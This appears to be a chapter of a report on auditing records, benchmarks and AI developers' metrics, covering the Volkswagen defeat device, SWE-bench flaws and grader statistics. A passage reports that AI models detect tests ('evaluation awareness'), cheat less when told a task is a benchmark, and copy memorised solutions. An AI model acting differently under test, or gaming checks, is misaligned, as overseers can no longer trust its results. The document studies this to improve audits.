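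A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole record. If a hospital sends an outside auditor the fingerprint of its waiting-time log every night, anyone who later edits the log will produce a different code, and the auditor will notice. But the fingerprint doesn't prevent a clerk from entering a false time in the first place. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade all the evidence by the weakest record that the conclusion depends on, because someone who wants to mislead the auditor will alter that one.

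The grades are ranked by what each safeguard can detect. The ranking doesn't show how often people tamper with records, or whether the higher grades are worth adopting. Even grade 3 can't guarantee that a record is true. Officials in the Chinese city of Linfen blocked the air inlets of pollution sensors, and perfectly secure records would have preserved the false readings.

### Records that leave things out

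Preventing tampering doesn't make a record complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses by taking fingerprints of the pages. It excluded 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its built-in limit. The fingerprint of such a page is genuine, but it covers only the part before the limit.

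Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore keep coverage separate from the grade. They want each important record to show whether the observation was completed, which population it came from, and what the record-keeper left out and why. If a record lacks this information, auditors should draw conclusions only about the part that was observed.

These omissions seem to have been accidental, but omissions can also be convenient. American states run the monitors that show whether their air meets federal limits, and each monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled data in a quarter. The EPA ignores the missing days, which amounts to assuming they were like the others. Suppose a monitor records an average of 14 micrograms of fine particles on 68 days of a 90-day quarter, and the average on the 22 missing days is 22. The reported figure is 14, but the true average is about 16. If the limit is 15,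 the area seems to comply when it doesn't, even though every reading is accurate.

In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A nearby monitor in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether the monitor also tended to stop when officials expected bad air. They examined 21 days between 2007 and 2014 for which Jersey City issued a pollution alert. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of scheduled days, but on alert days the share was 28 percentage points lower.

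They then tested 1,359 monitors across the country. With so many tests, some monitors will look suspicious by chance, so the researchers compared each monitor's record with its own record around randomly chosen dates. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious if its county was already breaking the federal limits. This differs from the response to published sampling dates, in which people polluted less on monitored days, because here the pollution continued but went unrecorded.

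EPA officials suggested an innocent explanation, that local staff take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for bad air. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors then missed the pollution peaks the maintenance was supposed to prepare them for. The pattern doesn't prove intent at any particular site, but the officials agreed it was worth telling local agencies their data looked unusual.

One remedy is to estimate the missing readings. Mu and colleagues used readings from monitors within 20 miles, which could fill 38.6% of the gaps in the fine-particle data. They also used a model based partly on satellite data, which could fill all of them. Estimated pollution was very high more often on days the suspicious monitors missed than on days they recorded. At the other monitors, estimated pollution looked similar on missed and recorded days.

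When auditors have no such estimates, they can calculate the lowest and highest possible pass rates. If a quarter of the cases are missing and 95% of the rest pass, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 71% to 96%. Reporting that range, or counting the missing cases as failures, also gives the auditee a reason to supply the data.

### Tests that the auditee can recognise

A complete and genuine record can still mislead if it covers only behaviour during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example. American regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed driving routine. Volkswagen's software detected these conditions and turned the emission controls up for the test, then down on the road.

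In 2014, West Virginia University researchers working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation published emissions measurements from three diesel cars, which they had tested on the road with portable instruments. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, from another manufacturer, generally met the limit. Volkswagen recalled cars that December to update their software, but California's regulator retested them and found that the problem remained. In September 2015, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

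The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and its staff had no reason to favour Volkswagen. A surprise test wouldn't have helped, because the software reacted to the test conditions. Repeating the test would have produced the same false result. The road measurements revealed the problem because they were taken in ordinary driving conditions. In 2017 the European Union began requiring road tests as well as laboratory tests for new car models. Traffic, weather and route vary on the road, which makes a test harder for software to detect.

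AI models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability known as **evaluation awareness**. Nobody has to program it. A model may detect that a scenario is implausibly dramatic or that a task looks like a benchmark question, and then behave differently.

Developers have begun to measure how often models suspect they are being tested, and they publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models did. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so researchers look for signs of suspicion in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

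The newest figures are higher than the 29% for Mythos Preview, but they aren't comparable with it because they use a stricter definition. The 29% counted suspicion alone, while the newer figures count only transcripts in which internal signs of suspicion were linked to something the model chose to do. By that definition, the rate was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Evaluation awareness is also rising in China. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to near American levels within months. The finding came from the laboratory Neo Research, and *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

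### What awareness does to the result

These rates don't show how wrong the test results are. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If it suspects 40% of tests and never suspects a test in ordinary use, the tests will show misbehaviour in 6.8% of cases, while the rate in ordinary use is 10%. If the model behaved the same way whatever it suspected, even 100% awareness wouldn't distort the results. So the auditor needs to know how much the model's behaviour changes as well as how often it suspects a test. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 says little or nothing about the size or direction of this change.

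Comparing the transcripts in which the model suspected a test with the others wouldn't show whether suspicion changed its behavior. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Mythos Preview voiced clear suspicion mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to look like tests. A model might behave differently in such scenarios even if it suspected nothing. Researchers need to change the suspicion and keep the scenario the same. Anthropic has tried one way of doing this, by suppressing the internal signs of awareness in Mythos Preview.

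A simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result covers one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that two versions of a model can differ greatly in how far their test results apply outside the test.

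A model's beliefs about a test can also make it look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. The correct purpose and a false one had opposite effects. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

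Both results may be right, since they concern different models and tasks. But together they rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that every model behaves a little worse in real use than in tests. The gap has to be measured for each model by comparing test results with a sample of real use. OpenAI has begun to track it.

### When the reference goes wrong

For more than a century, the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over about 100 years, its official copies became an average of roughly 50 micrograms heavier relative to it. Nobody could tell whether the copies had gained mass or the original had lost it, because a gap between two measurements doesn't show which one has changed. In 2019 scientists replaced the cylinder with a definition based on a constant of nature. Most auditors have no such constant and depend on an answer key or a person's judgement, either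 of which can be wrong.

Errors in an answer key matter more as the system being tested improves. Suppose 5% of a key's answers are wrong. A system that is really right 80% of the time will disagree with the key on about 24% of questions, and it will be right in a sixth of those cases. A system that is right 99% of the time will disagree on about 6%, and it will be right in five-sixths of them. Most of a strong system's apparent errors are therefore mistakes in the key, even if the same key was good enough to test a weak system.

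An expert should re-examine every disagreement between the system and the answer key, without knowing which answer came from the key, and also check a random sample of the agreements. Checking only the disagreements finds just the errors that made the system look worse. If the key and the system share a mistake, they agree and nobody looks again. Shared mistakes are especially likely when developers use AI models to write the key. Kohli chose an older test over its successor because the new version took some of its answers from models related to the graders.

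An answer key can also be wrong because the question was unclear. Some of the AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues counted as failures had implemented an ambiguous instruction about angles differently from the reference program. If several competent checkers disagree with the reference in the same way, the auditor should re-read the definition before blaming them.

Human inspectors become less reliable when they are tired or rarely find anything. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel found that food-safety inspectors recorded fewer violations as the working day went on, and fewer when a visit was likely to make them finish late. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

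This is a particular problem for audits, because a successful audit programme makes faults rarer, which makes its inspectors worse at spotting them. Airports deal with this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The added images keep screeners used to finding weapons and let managers measure how many they miss.

### Audits as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that an entire audit programme can also stop checking what it is supposed to check. British governments had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. The quality of teaching or nursing is hard to audit, so these organisations produced things that were easier to audit, such as written procedures and files proving that staff had followed them. The auditors then checked the files. Power called such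 audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure the public without necessarily revealing much about the work.

Power described two ways organisations respond to audits. Some create an office to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, so the audit costs money and changes nothing. In others, staff reorganise their work around what auditors can check, which may make the work worse. Power also noticed that when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more auditing rather than question the method.

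Critics replied that Power used the word "audit" too broadly, for everything from checking accounts to setting performance targets, and offered little systematic evidence of how common empty audits were. The philosopher Onora O'Neill accepted much of Power's complaint in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures but still wanted accountability. She argued for fewer targets and more independent judgement by people with enough time and experience to assess the work itself.

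The Gujarat experiment supports parts of both positions. The old pollution audits came close to Power's description, but the reform that reduced pollution was a better audit. Power's criticism is therefore stronger against compliance audits than against audits that take a new measurement. Those can also drift into checking paperwork, because reading a file is cheaper than measuring a chimney's emissions.

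An organisation can watch for that drift by recording how much of its auditors' time goes into new measurements and how often their findings change a metric. If no audit has changed a figure for years, the figures may be accurate or the audits may have become a formality. Planting a few errors and seeing whether the auditors find them would help to show which.

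## Checking AI benchmarks, automated graders and self-estimates against reality

An AI developer can usually rerun a test within hours, but a rerun repeats any fault in the test. To find the fault, someone has to examine the test questions, grade the same answers by hand, or time the work that the AI is supposed to speed up.

### How benchmark scores go wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers report the share of tasks a model passes, and readers treat that share as a sign of how well the model would do similar work elsewhere.

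**Contamination** weakens that link when a model has seen the tasks or their answers in training, because its score then partly measures memory. This can happen unintentionally, since developers train models on huge collections of public text that can include the benchmark. **Saturation** occurs when the leading models all score close to the maximum, so the benchmark can barely distinguish them or show further progress. By January 2026, models scored above 90% on some popular benchmarks. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors, gives this as the reason for building a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam.

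Harder questions are also harder to write correctly. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. The researchers chose text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam. Such errors matter most near saturation, when models make few real mistakes.

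### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that developers fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

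By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any problem they found.

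The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had not reliably solved, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If those tasks were impossible and all the others were sound, no model could legitimately score above about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

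OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software release had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

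These probes show that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this exposure added to their scores. The benchmark's two faults also have opposite effects, since unfair tests lower scores and contamination raises them. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after less than five months, on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a new audit, in which an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.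 Engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

Some broken tasks were too easy because their tests accepted incomplete solutions, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. About another 25% had faults that should mostly make a task harder, so a model that failed all of those tasks would score at most about 75%. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some of them, either by guessing the missing requirements or by knowing the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives some support to the second explanation, reporting that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

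OpenAI doesn't describe a similar review of the 445 tasks that its filter passed, so the share of broken tasks may be higher. If auditors reviewed a random 100 of those tasks and found them all sound, they could be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the 445 were broken.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a fair set of tests measures only part of what makes code useful. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects whether they would accept the models' solutions. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks, from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each change.

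To find out how consistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. The automated score was still 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted one on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points before the adjustment. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

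Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which may not matter much to a company that wants to know whether AI can produce working code. In others, the code didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else, which shows that the tests passed code that didn't work.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI-written change as a good human one. They may also have recognised some of the old human changes, which would have made the human baseline too high. More importantly, each model had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. For this reason, METR says its result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

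METR's figures seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests were too strict. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, drawn from 27 tasks, and found an acceptable change for only one task. But the sample is small, and METR's maintainers judged particular solutions, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution. A solution that failed an unfair test might still have been bad.

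### One good answer or a reliable one

A benchmark can have a perfect answer key and still mislead people who need a model to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

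The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries, they could solve every question family. But when they had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between a model's best and consistent performance ranged from 8 to 80 points.

The right figure depends on the job. Someone who can check each answer and ask again cares mostly about the best of several tries, while an automated process needs consistency. If each step has a 97% chance of success and errors are independent, a 20-step process will finish without an error only 54% of the time.

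Each family grew from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and the 85.8% does not estimate how reliably models handle easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues work for Google, whose models were among those tested, but outsiders can rerun the fifth of the exam that Google has made public.

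### Checking an automated grader

AI graders are useful for judging answers that have no single correct form a program could test for, such as summaries or medical advice. To check a grader, people label a random sample of the answers without seeing its grades, and an auditor compares their labels with the grades.

Take the invented example of an automated checker that passed 92% of cases, when auditors who re-checked 400 of them found a true rate of 83%. The full comparison looks like this:

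| | People pass it | People fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | 328 | 40 |
| Grader fails it | 4 | 28 |

The simplest statistic is raw agreement. Here the grader and the people agree on 356 of the 400 cases, or 89%. That sounds good, but a useless grader that passed everything would agree with them on 83%. Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for agreement by chance:

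κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both would pass a case 0.92 × 0.83 of the time and both would fail it 0.08 × 0.17 of the time, so they would agree 0.777 of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.777) / (1 − 0.777), or 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

If the grader is meant to catch bad answers, the share it catches is more informative than either number. The people failed 68 answers, and the grader caught 28 of those, or 41%. A safety team that looked only at the 89% might not realise that the grader was missing most of the bad answers. For grades on a scale, auditors often use a correlation instead, but a grader that gives every answer two marks too many will still have a perfect correlation with the human marks.

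People sometimes disagree with each other too, which limits how much agreement an auditor can expect from a grader. The physics paper *The Answer Is Not the Argument* set aside nine of its questions to measure agreement between human raters. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, so a grader that matched past decisions 95% of the time would probably be copying those decisions rather than judging the code.

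OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared AI agents with human engineers as reviewers. It found no task that the agents flagged as broken but most of the engineers judged sound, so the agents seem to have raised few false alarms. But the agents found 49 fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, and they were especially likely to miss tests that let bad solutions through. For the kinds of fault that the agents flagged, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The two reviews weren't fully independent, since the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

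Any agreement figure applies to one grader and one set of answers. Suppose the developer in the example releases a better model that is right 95% of the time. The grader hasn't changed, so it still catches 41% of bad answers and wrongly fails 1.2% of good ones.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 83% | 95% |
| Grader's pass rate | 92% | 96.8% |
| Gap | 9 points | 1.8 points |
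| Raw agreement | 89% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Share of bad answers caught | 41% | 41% |

Raw agreement rises by seven points even though the grader has not improved. An auditor who kept subtracting the old gap of 9 points would put the new model at about 88% instead of 95%. In practice, the share of mistakes the grader catches may also change, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Auditors therefore need fresh human labels for each new model.

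When the developer updates the grader, auditors can run the old and new versions on the same stored answers. Any difference in the grades must come from the grader, and auditors can compare both sets with human labels to see which version is more accurate. This works only if the developer hasn't tuned the grader on those answers.

### What developers believed and what they recorded

Some internal metrics are people's estimates of how much AI helps them. Software companies often ask their staff for such estimates, and the answers can influence what the companies buy and how fast they expect progress to be. METR tested these estimates in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

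Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Random assignment decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The programmers predicted the effect of AI before they started and estimated it again at the end. A second round, which began in August 2025, included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

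| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |
| Measured, from August 2025, returning programmers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured, from August 2025, new programmers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

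In the first round, AI slowed the programmers down by about a fifth, but they thought it had saved them a fifth of their time. Their estimates after finishing the tasks were at most a few percentage points closer to the truth than their estimates beforehand.

The programmers recorded their own hours, so the measured times weren't wholly independent of them. But METR also had screen recordings, and its staff reviewed 143 hours of them in detail. Biased timekeeping is an unlikely explanation anyway, because people who believed that AI was saving them time would have had to exaggerate their hours on the tasks where they used it.

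One participant, in a post titled *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, reports holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, so the 19% slowdown may not apply to all of the programmers' work. But this can't easily explain why they misjudged AI's effect on the tasks they did submit, since the estimate and the measurement cover the same tasks.

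By the second round, holding tasks back had become a serious problem. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it considers its figures very weak evidence of how much faster.

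*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the second round, estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on the tasks where programmers had expected AI to help substantially. The programmers' forecasts may therefore help identify which tasks suit AI, even if they don't reliably predict the size of the benefit.

Estimates have since grown much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Value may rise less than speed because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, such as building an elaborate chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.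 Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

A newer study design lets every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone spent eight hours making the same AI-training software run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants can't hold back tasks in this design, because METR chooses the task. But the pilot used only one task, and it measured the newer model's advantage over the older one, not over working without AI.

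### Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of its research

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so Claude was in effect helping to assess its own contribution.

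The figure may still be right. Models can read far more project records than people can, and a rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for a small rating error to explain. But models tend to overrate other models from the same company, as the tests of AI graders showed. If Anthropic used a newer model for the August ratings than for the February ones, the change of rater could explain part of the rise.

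An independent audit would start by defining "led" clearly enough that two people judging the same project would usually agree. If Claude proposes an experiment, a researcher rewrites the plan and Claude then runs it, it isn't obvious whether Claude led the project. The auditors would also have to decide how to weight projects. If Claude leads many small projects, for example, its share might be much higher by number of projects than by hours of skilled work.

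Outsiders should then draw a random sample from a complete list of the company's research, including abandoned work. People who know the field but don't work for Anthropic would rate each project from the original records, because a summary written by Claude could have the same bias as Claude's ratings. If the true share were 26%, an estimate from 400 equally weighted projects would have a margin of error of about four points. To confirm the rise, the auditors would also need to rate projects from February by the same rules. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data and have them monitor metrics such as this one.

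METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the result varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. These estimates can't confirm the 26%, because the share of projects a model leads doesn't determine how much speed it adds. They also depend on benchmark scores, which contamination and saturation can distort.

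### Comparing test results with real use

A developer can check its pre-release tests by recording what they predict and comparing that with the model's behaviour after release. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, with forecasts for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. It made them using a method called Deployment Simulation, in which it takes past conversations between users and an earlier model, removes that model's reply and has the new model answer instead. Automated graders then count how often the new answers contain each kind of behaviour.

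For behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. A set of deliberately difficult prompts, the more traditional kind of test, was right in 7 of 13, about as often as chance. In tests across several models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour forecast to occur 10 times in 100,000 replies might actually occur 15 times, or about 7.

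*OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a summary of the research, says that the simulation's results were more mixed when OpenAI included behaviours whose rates had hardly changed, particularly compared with simply assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. That assumption is hard to beat when little changes. The simulation is more useful for spotting changes, which are what a developer most needs to know about before a release.

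Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled as tests. It identified conventional benchmarks as tests nearly every time. Work with outside tools is the hardest behaviour to simulate, because the new model may open a file or run a program that the old one never used. OpenAI uses another model to invent plausible tool responses, and any mistake by that model can make the forecast wrong.

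The comparison is also weaker if the same graders score both the simulation and the real conversations. A kind of misbehaviour that the graders can't recognise would be missing from both counts, so the forecast would look accurate. People would have to read a random sample of real conversations to find it.

Outsiders can run a rougher version using WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. OpenAI found that, for three of its models, forecasts based on WildChat differed from the real rates by a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but outsiders could easily miss a doubling in a problem's rate between two versions of a model. They would still depend on OpenAI for the real rates, because only the company can see how people use its models.

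### Expiry dates for benchmarks

Most of these audits took place because someone became suspicious. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco propose that regulators, standards bodies or independent auditors instead review regularly whether each metric still tracks what it should. Every major set of tests would expire on a set date unless a review had confirmed that it still worked. Evaluators with different incentives would take part, so that no single interest could control the result.

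They compare the current situation to that of the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a slightly misshapen mirror. The contractor had tested the mirror with badly calibrated instruments, and nobody had made an effective independent check. They argue that developers who replace each failed benchmark with a harder one are similarly repairing a measuring instrument without asking why it failed.

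The essay suggests four warning signs: scores that suddenly reach the maximum, a shrinking gap between the best models, evidence that test questions have entered training data, and benchmark gains that don't appear in real use. The first two are easy to monitor because they need only the scores. But scores also bunch near the maximum when several models have really mastered a task, so these signs can justify an audit but can't determine its outcome. The last sign takes the most work to check because it needs an independent measurement, like METR's review by maintainers. Measuring what models can do is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* for public models' abilities relevant to AI research.

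Expiry dates would help with some faults more than others. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified for 18 months before dropping it, so a compulsory review after a year could have found the contamination up to six months earlier. But SWE-Bench Pro had unfair tests and misleading descriptions from the start, and OpenAI withdrew its support within five months, long before a yearly review. An audit before anyone relied on that benchmark would have been more useful.

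The essay doesn't discuss the main drawback of retiring benchmarks, which is that scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. The best score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and at first only 23.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Because the tests differ, the two sets of scores can't show whether models were improving at programming faster or slower than before. The problem affects public information too. The Center for AI Safety moved its dashboard of AI progress to the newer test, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains, and would have to break the series again to follow OpenAI's latest advice.

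One solution is to run the same models on both benchmarks for a while. Suppose model A scores 70% on the old benchmark and 30% on the new one, and model B scores 80% and 45%. A 10-point difference on the old benchmark then corresponds to a 15-point difference on the new one, so an earlier model that scored 60% on the old benchmark would probably have scored about 15% on the new one.

This works only if the old benchmark is still sound. If contamination had added five points to model B's old score, its true score would be 75%, and five old points would correspond to 15 new ones. The earlier model's score would then come out at zero. The overlap should therefore happen before the old benchmark becomes unreliable, which is easier to arrange when the expiry date is known in advance than after a sudden retraction. Planned retirement could keep scores more comparable than abandoning benchmarks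 once they have visibly failed, as happens now.

Auditors can fix some faults without a new benchmark. If developers keep their models' answers, auditors can remove the broken tasks and recalculate every past score on the rest. That can't undo contamination, but benchmark designers can watch for it by keeping some questions secret, as Google does with most of Humanity's First Exam. If the public and secret questions are equally hard, a growing difference between a model's scores on them suggests that it has seen the public ones. The secret questions can then continue the old series, as long as they stay secret.

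Expiry dates also give power to whoever conducts the review. OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it has rejected, and The Stack reports that it withdrew support for SWE-Bench Pro in the same week as a new model release. Nothing suggests that OpenAI acted for commercial reasons, and others had reached similar conclusions. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro, and the research group Epoch AI now labels the older test, *SWE-bench Verified*, "Flawed" on its page. Still, a developer would gain from retiring a benchmark on which its scores had stalled and keeping one on which they were rising, so the decision should belong to someone with no model in the ranking.

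## Outside audits of AI developers

AI developers keep private most of the metrics that guide their decisions, including safety test results for unreleased models and records of how often monitoring software catches an AI agent misbehaving. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but outsiders need the company's permission to check these internal metrics. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside teams access, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors.

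### What an auditor can examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessors still work only with public information and released products. An assessor can send a chatbot thousands of questions and count the bad answers, which gives a second measurement of that product. But the assessor can't see how the company calculated its own figures, or test a model that only the company's staff use.

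The paper proposes giving auditors much deeper access, covering model internals, training, computing use, decision records and staff interviews. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The 48 contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of work, so the paper is partly a case for more of it.

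Each kind of evidence has its own weakness.

| Evidence | What it can show | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How it behaves on tests that the auditor designs | It may behave differently in real use |
| Logs and transcripts | What models did during training and internal use | The company may have left things out or changed them |
| The company's tests and graders | Whether a low score for deception, say, means little deception | The auditor may share the testers' blind spots |
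| Safety claims | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | The biggest risk may be one the company made no claim about |
| Staff | Problems that nobody wrote down | Employees may be afraid to speak |

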